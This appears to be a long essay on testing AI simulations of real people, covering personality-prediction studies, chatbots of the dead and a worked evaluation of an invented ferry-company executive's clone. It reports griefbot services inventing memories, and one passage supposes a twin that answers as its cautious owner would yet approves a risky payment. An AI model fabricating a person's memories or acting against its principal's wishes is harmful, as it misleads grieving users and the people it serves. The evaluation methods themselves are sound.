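*Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, published in November 2026, tested this with the Facebook posts of 125 people who had also taken a personality questionnaire. GPT-4 and three small open models read each person's posts and filled in a 60-item questionnaire as that person. The researchers compared the resulting trait scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, with the scores from the person's own answers.

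For openness to experience, GPT-4's average error was 0.50. Drawing scores at random from a large population survey gave an error of 0.68, so GPT-4 seemed to have learned something from the posts. But Google's Gemma, when it had read no posts at all, did slightly better, with an error of 0.47. The researchers then divided the people by their real scores:

| People's real openness | GPT-4's average error |
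|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | About 1.1 |
| Middle half | About 0.4 |
| Highest quarter | About 0.2 |

People in this group were typically very open, with a median score of 4.25, so a model that assumed everyone was open would be close for most of them and badly wrong for the few who were conventional. The models' default guess for openness was high, but for other traits their guesses often stayed near the middle and were wrong for people with very high or very low scores.

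Giving GPT-4 more of a person's posts didn't reliably reduce its error. When the researchers tried this for the six people who had written the most, the error sometimes fell, sometimes rose and sometimes hardly changed. When the models had people's real trait scores instead of posts, GPT-4 reproduced extraversion and neuroticism well across the whole range, while the three smaller models were less reliable at the extremes. So for GPT-4, at least, part of the difficulty was inferring people's traits from their posts.

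These models are far behind those of late 2026, and newer ones may handle unusual people better. But part of the problem will remain with any model. Some people land in the lowest quarter because they happened to give low answers that day, and they would probably score a little higher on a retest. The evaluator should divide the retest scores into the same quarters to see how much of the error at the extremes comes from changes in people's own answers.

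### From answers to conduct

A questionnaire records what people say about themselves, so predicting their answers well doesn't guarantee predicting their behavior well. Park and colleagues could check this because their participants had played games for real money. In one of them, the trust game, the first player can send any part of a sum to a second player. The researchers triple the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to give back.

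Personal data did not improve the predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for the demographic simulation and 0.29 for the combined one. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own retest answers differed from their first answers by 0.21. The researchers also fine-tuned an open model on other participants' interviews, surveys and choices. This reduced the error to 0.24, but only because the model gave nearly everyone the same answer.

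In the prisoner's dilemma, the combined simulations came close to the participants' overall cooperation rate but gave almost no indication of which participants would cooperate. Each player chooses whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $6 each, and if both defect, they get $4 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $8 and the other player gets $2. Among the participants, 64% cooperated. The combined simulations cooperated 70% of the time and the demographic ones 98% of the time. The combined simulations' choices correlated at only 0.04 with the participants' choices.

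This is partly because the games are hard to predict. Participants' own choices in the prisoner's dilemma, made two weeks apart, correlated at just 0.31. The two-hour interviews covered subjects such as family, health and politics, and contained little evidence of how people would play. Claude read 200 transcripts and found none in which the person said how they would play. It found some basis for inferring a choice in only 5.5% of cases.

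The participants also took part in five psychology experiments, and the simulations exaggerated the effects. The combined simulation's effects were typically nearly five times as large as the real ones. A researcher who used the interview simulations to plan four of these experiments would recruit 3 to 20 people per group, but would need 21 to 145 to detect the real effects.

In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues found that language models' answers to personality questionnaires did not reliably predict how the models behaved in other tasks. Assigning a model a persona changed its questionnaire answers as intended, but had little or no consistent effect on its behaviour. A twin might therefore answer a questionnaire as its cautious owner would, and then approve a risky payment.

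If a simulation will make or influence decisions, the withheld answers should be decisions. Suppose a company lets its staff try out proposals on an AI double of its chief executive. To test the double, the company could collect 100 proposals that the chief executive has already accepted or rejected, keep those decisions out of the double's archive, and count how many the double predicts correctly. It should also count the chief executive's rejections, because if there are 80, a double that rejects every proposal will be right 80% of the time.

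## Testing a simulation of someone who has died

A living chief executive can expose a mistake in his AI double by making a decision that it failed to predict. If the person being simulated has died, the evaluator can't collect new answers, or repeat old questions to find out how steady the person's opinions were. The people who can best judge the simulation are usually grieving, and they often wrote the description or supplied the messages that it uses.

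An interview in *Remember You* shows how hard it can be to check a simple fact after someone has died. A woman showed an old photograph to a chatbot of her grandmother. It replied that the day had been windy, and that the woman had refused to wear her scarf and had wrapped it around her grandmother's neck. The woman had no memory of this. She began to wonder whether she had forgotten it or the chatbot had made it up, but she could no longer ask her grandmother, the only other person who would have known.

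### What mourners have reported

Most research on these chatbots consists of interviews. For *The "Conversation" about Loss* (2023), Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues interviewed ten mourners. Five had used a simulation of the person they lost, and the other five had used a chatbot as a friend or partner. Manning and colleagues had 16 people try two chatbots for about 20 minutes each, one that spoke as the dead person and one that only described that person. All 26 people interviewed for *Remember You* had used a chatbot of a dead person for at least a month, most of them on Doubao, a general-purpose Chinese chatbot.

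Manning and colleagues' participants discussed accuracy mainly in terms of tone and wording. One woman said her grandmother would have called her "mija", a Spanish endearment, but would never have used the chatbot's other Spanish phrases. Another found the replies too long and dry, more like emails than texts. A third thought the chatbot that described her grandmother was more like her grandmother than the one that spoke as her, because her grandmother "just talked at you" and never held a dialogue. This resemblance was accidental, because the researchers did not know about the habit.

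One man told Xygkou and colleagues that the simulation of his father had offered to pray for him, which was "definitely something my father would do". The prayer moved him, although he said it was what "any pastor would say".

Mistakes didn't always spoil the impression. A man talking to a simulation of his fiancée noticed when it wrote something "completely nonsensical or weird", but still found the experience valuable. In *Remember You*, one woman corrected her chatbot, telling it, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." A man whose simulated uncle kept forgetting things attributed this to his uncle's age.

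Users also chose what the chatbot would know. One woman left out anything about her grandmother that might shame the family. Another said she was gradually forgetting how stubborn and stern her father had been, because she didn't want him to become like that. If she judged two simulations of him, she might well prefer the gentler one, even if the sterner one was more accurate.

These three studies recorded how people experienced the chatbots. None compared a simulated reply with what the dead person had written in the same situation, so none measured fidelity. The participants had chosen to use such a chatbot or agreed to try one, so the interviews can't show how often mourners in general would find one convincing. Other recent work offers less direct evidence. *Thanabots, fantasy, and the ethics of mourning* (Hurtado Hurtado and Glynos, 2026) drew on news reports about users and interviews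 with potential users, and *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* (2026) studied what people thought of the idea.

Kidd and Nieto McAvoy (2025), in *Synthetic afterlives*, came closer to checking accuracy, because they tried four commercial services on their own data and knew the facts. Two of the services, Almaya and HereAfter, mainly organise and play back a person's recordings. The other two, Séance AI and You, Only Virtual, generate new replies. When one researcher told You, Only Virtual that she was "a funny and kind person", the phrase kept coming back in the chat. Séance AI wrote formally when given her emails and in short, excited sentences when given her WhatsApp messages, but it couldn't switch between the two styles as a person would. It also used cheerful emojis when discussing a death by drowning. Some of the memories the services produced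 were entirely made up.

These are real errors, and the researchers were well qualified to spot them. But they didn't count the errors or use decoys, and they knew whose data each system had. They also did much of the testing in autumn 2024, so the services may have improved since.

### Withholding part of the archive

Irene can't answer new questions, but she answered thousands of messages while she was alive. An evaluator can set some of her replies aside before anyone builds the simulation. The evaluator can then give the simulation the messages she was answering and compare its replies with hers.

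Withholding whole weeks of messages is safer than withholding scattered ones. If Irene told both her daughter and an old friend what she thought of a wedding, removing one message would leave her opinion in the other. Relatives who have read the withheld messages shouldn't write the simulation's personality profile, since they might put her answers into it.

Guo and colleagues used simple rules to turn their volunteer's chat history into prompts and replies. They joined messages that one person sent within two minutes of each other, paired messages with replies that came within five minutes, and dropped empty replies such as acknowledgements. The reply window should be longer for someone who answered her texts after supper, and letters have to be paired by hand. The evaluator should also drop replies that depend on news, such as "the boiler man's coming Thursday". No simulation could predict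 such a reply, and a judge would recognise it as real for reasons unrelated to Irene's character.

Suppose a granddaughter once texted Irene to ask whether she should give up the violin. A judge sees three replies in random order:

- Irene's own: "What does your mam think?"
- her chatbot's: "Stick at it, cariad, you'll be glad one day."
- a decoy, from a chatbot built on the messages of another retired school cook in Swansea: "Only if you don't love it any more, cariad."

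The judge ranks them from most to least like Irene. Her sister Bethan would be a good judge if she supplied no data and never saw this exchange. The granddaughter would not, because she may remember the answer. Judges should also do the test before they spend time with the chatbot, because it might change what they remember, as the story about the scarf nearly did.

Here are invented results for Bethan after 40 such exchanges. If she were guessing, each count would be about 20.

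| Comparison | Times out of 40 | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Irene's reply ranked above the decoy | 34 | Bethan can recognise her sister in short texts |
| Irene's chatbot ranked above the decoy | 27 | The chatbot is more like Irene than the other woman's chatbot is |
| Irene's reply ranked above her chatbot's | 30 | Bethan can still tell them apart |

The second row is the evidence of fidelity. Guessing would produce 27 or more about one time in 50. The first row is the positive control, so if that count had been close to 20, we could have learned very little from the other two. The evaluator should also use chatbots of several women as decoys, in case one is unusually unlike Irene.

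Withholding messages leaves fewer to build the simulation from. Guo and colleagues found that their best system's wording came closer to the volunteer's as they added earlier messages, until they had included about eight years' worth. Adding more made the match slightly worse. Losing a few months from a long archive may therefore matter little, but a family with only one year of texts would lose a large share of them.

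### What old messages cannot settle

A good result would show that the simulation can reproduce how Irene wrote and what she thought in the years the archive covers, but only for the side of her that appears in her messages. She may have told her husband things in person that she never put in a text.

The evaluator can get some idea of how a simulation's accuracy changes as its data gets older by building it from messages up to 2015 and testing it separately on messages from 2016, 2017 and 2018. If it does worse each year, Irene's views or habits were probably becoming less like those in the older messages. Where she answered much the same question twice, comparing her answers also gives a rough idea of how consistent she was.

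No test of this kind can show what Irene would say about events after her death. Brunet's ideal clone would change over the years as the original would have changed. An evaluator can check this for a living person by waiting a few years and asking again, but has nothing to compare Irene's clone with. Two simulations could do equally well on her old messages and give her grandson opposite advice about Toronto, and the evaluator might have no way to choose between them from the archive.

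People who know they are dying can leave better evidence. *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) describes how James Vlahos recorded about twelve hour-long interviews with his terminally ill father to build a chatbot called Dadbot. Michael Bommer, who had terminal cancer, recorded 300 phrases and answers about his life for a talking simulation made by the company Eternos. A dying person could also answer another 50 questions and leave the sealed answers with someone outside the company. Some questions could be about the future, such as what to tell a grandchild who wants to move abroad. Comparing the simulation's answers with the sealed ones would test how well it predicts the person's views at the time of recording, but not how those views might have changed.

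### If comfort is the purpose

Many mourners would say that this testing misses the point. Xygkou and colleagues ask whether fidelity is the "Holy Grail" for such chatbots, since their participants found comfort while knowing they were talking to a program. One man said he used the simulation of his fiancée to refresh his memory of her, "so that I could connect with the memory". In an interview with Coda Story, the philosopher Lucy Osler said that using a chatbot of the dead is about readjusting to a world without them, not denying their death. According to Undark (2024), most of Xygkou's participants talked to their chatbots for less than a year, and she saw this as a transitional stage in their grief.

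A test could also be cruel. One woman in *Remember You* felt guilty because she had once thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. When she talked to the chatbot, it felt as if her grandmother was forgiving her, though she said she knew it wasn't real. Showing her that a chatbot based on a stranger would have sounded just as warm and forgiving would do her no good, and she had made no claim that needed checking.

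The objection is right for private use like hers, but people who come for comfort may also ask for guidance. One man in Manning and colleagues' study told the chatbot he didn't know whether he was on the right path and asked what his grandfather would say. He thought the answer sounded like his grandfather. If he changed his career because of it, he would be relying on an untested prediction.

Fidelity also matters when the user never knew the dead person. One of Xygkou's participants, a software engineer, trained a chatbot on conversations with his late father and let his daughter talk to it. He explained things to her when the chatbot couldn't answer, but she had never met her grandfather, so she had no memories to check its answers against.

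Treating a chatbot's answers as a dead person's wishes or testimony can affect people who may get no comfort from the chatbot. If Irene's family asks a chatbot that simulates her who should have her house, someone could lose a home because of the answer. The family should look for anything she wrote or told people about who should have it. If they find nothing, the chatbot's answer is a guess and shouldn't count as her wish, however well the chatbot did when tested on her old messages.

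Companies that sell a likeness should also have to support their claims. Shi and DiFranzo examined the public pages of 93 services, including memorial sites, pet memorials and general tools for imitating people. The pages often promoted voice, personality or realism before explaining what the replies were based on. Forty-five services kept to scripts or recordings, and four tied their output to identifiable sources. The other 44 gave too little information to tell. The audit shows that many customers can't find out beforehand whether a remark will be something the person who died said or something a model made up. One person did most of the coding. The researchers didn't test the products, so the audit doesn't show how accurate they are.

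A company could instead promise only comfort, but that promise would need evidence too. In 2025, *Mental Health Professionals' Views on Artificial Intelligence as an Aide for Children* noted that nobody had yet tested the psychological effects of these chatbots.

### Consent and the burden on judges

Someone who agrees to be simulated hasn't necessarily agreed to let judges read their private messages, and some targets agreed to neither. Joshua Barbeau had the messages he needed to simulate his dead fiancée, Jessica Pereira, on the service Project December, but Shi and DiFranzo found no public record that she had agreed to it. Of the 93 services they examined, 53 relied on customers' word that they were entitled to create the simulation.

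Relatives may object as well. In 2024, the father of Qiao Renliang, a dead Chinese celebrity, said that nobody had consulted the family about an AI-generated video of his son, and he wanted it removed. An evaluator should get permission from whoever is responsible for the dead person's papers and from the people who exchanged messages with the dead person. Family disagreements are best settled before the judges see anything.

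The withheld replies are real words from someone the judges miss, and the judges may never have read them. Bethan might be delighted, or she might find a complaint about herself. Somebody outside the family should read the messages first and remove anything private or hurtful. Judges may also be upset to learn that they mistook a stranger's chatbot for their mother, and may fear that they are forgetting her. The evaluator can tell them in advance that people make such mistakes about living friends too, and let them choose whether to see their scores.

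Researchers can borrow some sensible precautions from earlier studies. Manning and colleagues asked participants whether they felt ready, kept a researcher on camera throughout, let them stop at any time and gave them information about counselling. The interviewers for *Remember You* paused when someone became distressed and switched to simpler questions. Kidd and Nieto McAvoy used their own data to avoid the risk of harming people who might be grieving.

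Relatives should be free to refuse without giving a reason. Michael Bommer welcomed his simulation, but his wife wasn't sure she would use it after his death. The evaluator can begin with old friends and former colleagues, who may know the target's manner well and find the task less painful. A widow or a child should be asked to judge only if the family plans to rely on the simulation's answers, not if they just want to exchange greetings with it.

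## Planning a complete test and interpreting the result

An evaluator can test a simulation of a living person much more fully than one of Irene, because a living person can answer new questions and make new decisions. Executives already use such simulations in public. Burleigh (2026), in *CEO of a $25.9 billion bank…*, reports that a chief executive used an AI clone of himself to present his bank's earnings. In IT Brew's *So you want to make a digital twin of your IT leader*, Helen Poitevin of the research firm Gartner says an executive's digital twin can help employees understand how the executive would answer a specific question.

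In this invented case, Nora Falk runs a ferry company. A firm has built a simulation of her from her emails, memos and recorded meetings, and says it "answers as she would". Nora wants her managers to consult it when she is away, and the board hires an evaluator to find out whether they should.

### Writing a claim that could turn out false

"Answers as she would" could refer to Nora's tone, her opinions or her decisions. Her managers mostly want to know whether she would approve something, so the evaluator makes decisions the main outcome. The evaluator and the firm agree on two claims:

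- Given a written proposal, the simulation accepts or rejects it as Nora did more often than the same model does with only public information about her.
- Colleagues who know Nora well can tell her answers from the simulation's no more than 60% of the time.

The firm has to agree to this wording before the test. Otherwise, it could respond to a poor result by saying that it had promised only her tone.

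To test the first claim, the evaluator takes 120 proposals that Nora decided on after the firm's archive ends, with no more than one from any project. She accepted 78 and rejected 42. The simulation receives the same briefing papers she had. The generic baseline is the same model with only her job description and public statements. Six weeks later, Nora decides on 60 of the proposals again to provide the retest benchmark.

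For the second claim, staff who had no part in building the simulation write 80 new questions, such as whether to keep the late Sunday sailing through the winter. Nora answers each in up to 60 words, which takes her about four hours, and the evaluator keeps the simulation's first answer to each. The firm also builds simulations of the finance director and the operations director as decoys. Both directors work for the same company as Nora, so a judge can't pick out her simulation just because its answers show knowledge of the ferry routes.

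The judges are 24 colleagues who have worked with Nora for at least two years. In each round, a judge reads two answers to one question, without names or greetings, and picks the one that is Nora's or more like hers. Each judge completes 35 rounds in random order, all on different questions:

- 20 rounds with Nora's answer and her simulation's;
- 10 rounds with her simulation's answer and a decoy's;
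- 5 rounds with Nora's answer and one that her deputy wrote while imitating her, as a positive control.

Random order matters because judges learn as they go. In the study by Wellyanto and colleagues, the friends who compared the AI with the real author had all read the AI's messages in an earlier round, and half had also spent a round imitating the author.

The judges should not have to say which answer a machine wrote. In *The Wade Test* (Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand, 2024), a company's employees judged answers from their chief executive and from an AI trained on the executive's earlier communications. The employees correctly identified the AI's answers 59% of the time. They also found an answer less helpful when they believed an AI had written it, whoever the real author was. Asking the judges about machines could therefore let a dislike of AI that has nothing to do with Nora affect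 their judgments.

### How many rounds the test needs

Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether colleagues can tell Nora from her simulation at all. Guessing gives 50% correct, and the evaluator would like to notice if the true rate is 65%. SAS's *The POWER Procedure*, part of the manual for a statistics program, gives a standard formula for the number of rounds:

*n* = [(1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

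Here *p*₀ is the rate from guessing and *p*₁ is the rate the evaluator wants to detect. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, counting both directions. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a true rate of *p*₁, at 80%. With *p*₀ = 0.5 and *p*₁ = 0.65, the formula gives [(0.980 + 0.401) / 0.15]², or about 85 independent rounds. An exact binomial test, which doesn't rely on the bell curve, needs about 90.

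The firm's claim that colleagues can barely tell the difference is harder to establish, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that any difference is small. In the study by Wellyanto and colleagues, for example, 13 correct choices out of 20 were not significantly better than guessing, but a test with 20 rounds would detect a true rate of 65% only about a quarter of the time. The easiest way for a firm to get a result of "no significant difference" would be to run a very small test.

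Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend equivalence testing instead. The evaluator decides how large a difference would matter, then tests whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, likewise bases this threshold on the smallest effect of interest, and recommends setting it in advance.

For Nora, the bounds are 40% and 60%. A colleague who recognises her answer in one round out of five and guesses in the rest will be right 60% of the time, which the board considers acceptable. The lower bound is needed because colleagues who choose the simulation's answer much more often than Nora's can also tell the two apart.

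If the true rate is exactly 50%, the number of rounds needed for 80% power is:

*n* = 0.5 × 0.5 × [(1.645 + 1.282) / 0.10]² ≈ 215

The 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk of error in each of the two tests, one for each bound. The 1.282 corresponds to a 10% chance that each test misses true equivalence, so both succeed 80% of the time. Wider bounds would require fewer rounds, but with bounds of 30% and 70%, the firm could call its simulation indistinguishable even if colleagues were right two times in three. If the true rate is 53% instead of 50%, the test needs more than 300 rounds because the rate is closer to the upper bound.

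The evaluator can calculate a 90% confidence interval for the rate and check whether all of it lies between 40% and 60%. With 215 independent rounds, that requires between 99 and 116 correct choices. A rate of 59%, like the one in the Wade test, is so close to the 60% limit that the evaluator would need about 6,500 rounds to get the whole interval inside the range.

### Why 480 rounds count as about 218

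These formulas assume that rounds are independent, but rounds with the same judge aren't. If one colleague notices that the simulation always ends with a question, she will be right 20 times out of 20 because of that single observation.

Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of rounds per judge and ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike one judge's results are. It is 0 if a judge's rounds are no more alike than rounds from different judges, and 1 if each judge is always right or always wrong. Dividing the total number of rounds by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent rounds.

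Suppose ρ is 0.05. If two colleagues judged 240 rounds each, the design effect would be 1 + 239 × 0.05, or about 13, and their 480 rounds would be equivalent to about 37 independent rounds. If 24 colleagues judged 20 rounds each, the design effect would be 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. Six colleagues also see each question, and their judgments may be correlated because some questions are easier than others. Assuming the same correlation for questions adds 5 × 0.05, which brings the design effect to 2.2. The 480 rounds are then equivalent to about 218 independent rounds, just over the 215 the evaluator needs.

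The 0.05 is a guess, so the evaluator should estimate the correlation again from the results. A hierarchical model can do this while it estimates the overall rate, because it also estimates how much judges and questions differ. Brunet recommends such a model for clone experiments. Adding judges helps much more than adding rounds per judge. If only six people at the company knew Nora well, no number of rounds could make up for having so few judges.

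### Fixing the analysis in advance

Before anyone sees a result, the evaluator gives the board and the firm a dated plan that specifies the main outcome, the bounds, the calculations, and which rounds to exclude, such as those in which a judge has discussed the question with Nora. The plan includes no separate score for facts, which would require likelihood ratios, because managers can look up facts such as a timetable themselves.

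The plan also specifies what the board will do with each result. *Determining sample size for progression criteria for pragmatic pilot RCTs* (Lewis, Bromley and colleagues, 2021) sets out a traffic-light system for small medical trials that lead up to larger ones. A red result means stop, amber means make changes, and green means go ahead.

The board cares most about Nora's refusals, because a manager who wrongly expects her to say yes may spend money. It sets the red zone at 50% or fewer of her refusals predicted correctly, and the green zone at 75% or more. According to Lewis and colleagues' sample-size tables, 42 refusals are enough for these limits. A simulation with a true accuracy of 75% on refusals has a 95% chance of predicting at least 27 of the 42 correctly, the minimum for doing significantly better than 50%.

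When there are several criteria, Lewis and colleagues base the overall verdict on the worst result. This is cautious, but it makes a good simulation less likely to pass. A simulation with a 90% chance of passing each of three independent tests has only a 73% chance of passing all three.

### The result

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions the simulation matched | 93 of 120 (78%) | 69% to 84% |
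| Lead over the generic baseline (81 of 120) | 10 points | 1.5 to 18.5 points |
| Nora's refusals predicted | 22 of 42 (52%) | 38% to 67% |
| Simulation chosen over a decoy | 168 of 240 (70%) | 63% to 77% |
| Nora chosen over her simulation | 269 of 480 (56%) | 49% to 63% |
| Nora chosen over her deputy | 97 of 120 (81%) | 73% to 89% |

The intervals for the judges' choices account for repeated judgments. The interval for the simulation's lead over the baseline accounts for both systems judging the same proposals. Only the simulation was right on 20 proposals, and only the baseline was right on eight.

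The first claim holds. Nora's data improved the predictions, though the improvement may have been very small, since the lower end of the interval is 1.5 points. Nora repeated 53 of 60 decisions (88%) in the retest, so the simulation's accuracy was about halfway between the baseline's accuracy and Nora's own consistency.

The results for refusals are less encouraging. The simulation correctly predicted 22, compared with only five for the baseline, but it approved 20 other proposals that Nora had turned down. A score of 22 is just inside the amber zone and well short of the 27 needed to do significantly better than 50%. Lewis and colleagues suggest major changes when a result falls in that part of the zone.

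The evidence on the second claim is inconclusive. The 95% interval for the judges' choices includes 50%, so the test hasn't shown that colleagues can tell Nora from her simulation. But the 90% interval, which decides equivalence, runs from 50.5% to 61.6%, extending past the upper equivalence bound. If the evaluator had treated all 480 rounds as independent, the 90% interval would have run from 52.3% to 59.8%, and the firm would have passed. The colleagues told Nora's answers from her deputy's 81% of the time, so the evaluator can't attribute the inconclusive result to their inability to judge.

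The evaluator could reasonably report that the simulation reflects something specific to Nora and predicts her decisions better than a generic model, but that it approves proposals too often. Managers might use it to prepare for a meeting with her, but they shouldn't treat its approval as hers. The firm could add her reasons for past refusals to the archive and test the simulation again, but it would need new proposals because it has already seen the results for these ones.

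### From one executive to a product

Suppose the firm's website presents Nora's 70% against the decoys as evidence that its method works. The figure comes from one simulation of one person, and Nora may be unusually easy to imitate because she writes a lot and holds firm opinions.

Adding rounds can't solve this. Suppose that, across the firm's clients, the true rate against decoys averages 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points. Then about one client in six will have a true rate of 70% or more. Ten thousand further rounds would measure the accuracy of Nora's simulation very precisely but provide almost no information about the next client's. With 20 clients chosen at random, the differences between clients would add a standard error of only 10/√20, or 2.2 points, to the estimated average. To test the method, the evaluator would do better to divide 480 rounds among 20 clients than to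 run them all with Nora.

The clients also have to be representative of the people the firm wants to sell to. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) predicts that manager clones will spread from executives to middle and line managers as costs fall, and those managers may have no speeches or interviews for a model to learn from. Brunet also recommends building several clones of each target, since two clones built from the same data may differ.

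Wellyanto and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own work. The same man was the target, built the system, helped design the test and recruited his friends as judges. They suggest repeating the test with an outside target and judges recruited by someone else. Peng and colleagues tested enough twins to draw some conclusions about prompting a model with people's survey answers, but a twin built from years of emails might do better or worse.

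### Reading mixed results

Tests like Nora's often give results that seem to contradict one another.

| Result | Likeliest explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Judges rate the target's own simulation and the decoys equally high | The answers are general enough to fit all the targets | Have judges rank the simulations on questions that divide the real people |
| The simulation fools strangers but not acquaintances | It matches the type of person but not the individual | Ask acquaintances what gave it away, then test that feature separately |
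| Facts are right but opinions are wrong | The system finds facts in the archive but fills gaps with typical opinions | Search the archive for the target's opinions, and see whether adding them helps |
| Average accuracy is good, but answers don't correlate across people | Every simulation answers much like the average person | Score each simulation against other people's answers |
| Judges can't pick out the real person | The questions reveal too little, or the judges don't know the target well enough | Change the questions or the judges, and repeat the positive control before testing the simulation again |

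These explanations can be wrong. If Nora trained the operations director for ten years, the two may give the same answers, and judges would be right to rate both simulations highly. The evaluator can check this by having judges compare the two people's own answers. Acquaintances may also recognize a simulation only because it lacks information about last week's storm.

A low correlation across people can also mean that the people are inconsistent, which a retest would reveal. Even a low correlation can reflect some information about individuals. In the studies by Peng and colleagues, the correlation was weak on average but positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, so the twins captured a little about individuals for almost every outcome.

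### A test for one afternoon and five colleagues

Most people who try a simulation have no board, budget or statistician. With five colleagues who know the target, they can still find out whether the target's data changes the simulation enough for others to notice.

1. Find a second person with a similar job who agrees to take part, and build a decoy with the same model and prompt, using that person's messages in place of the target's.
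2. Write six questions on which the two might disagree. Put them to both simulations and keep the first answers.
3. Have someone who won't talk to the judges remove names, greetings and sign-offs, and toss a coin to decide which answer comes first in each pair.
4. Send the pairs to the colleagues separately, and ask them to choose the answer that is more like the target's.
5. Do the same with six other questions that the two people have answered themselves, to check that the colleagues can recognise the target.

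This gives 30 choices between the simulations. Guessing would produce 20 or more correct choices about one time in 20. If the true rate is 75%, the colleagues will reach 20 about nine times in ten, but if it is 65%, only about half the time. These figures assume independent choices, and the choices may not be independent because five people are judging the same six questions. Twenty correct choices are therefore a good reason to run a larger test but not strong evidence on their own.

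A score below 20 doesn't show that the simulation is generic. Even if every choice is independent, 18 correct choices are compatible with a true rate from about 42% to 75%. A score of 30 wouldn't show that the simulation could pass for the target, since the judges never compare the two, or that it would make the same decisions as the target. A tester could check the decisions by spending another afternoon collecting 20 that the target has already made, but 20 are enough to identify only a very poor or very good simulation.
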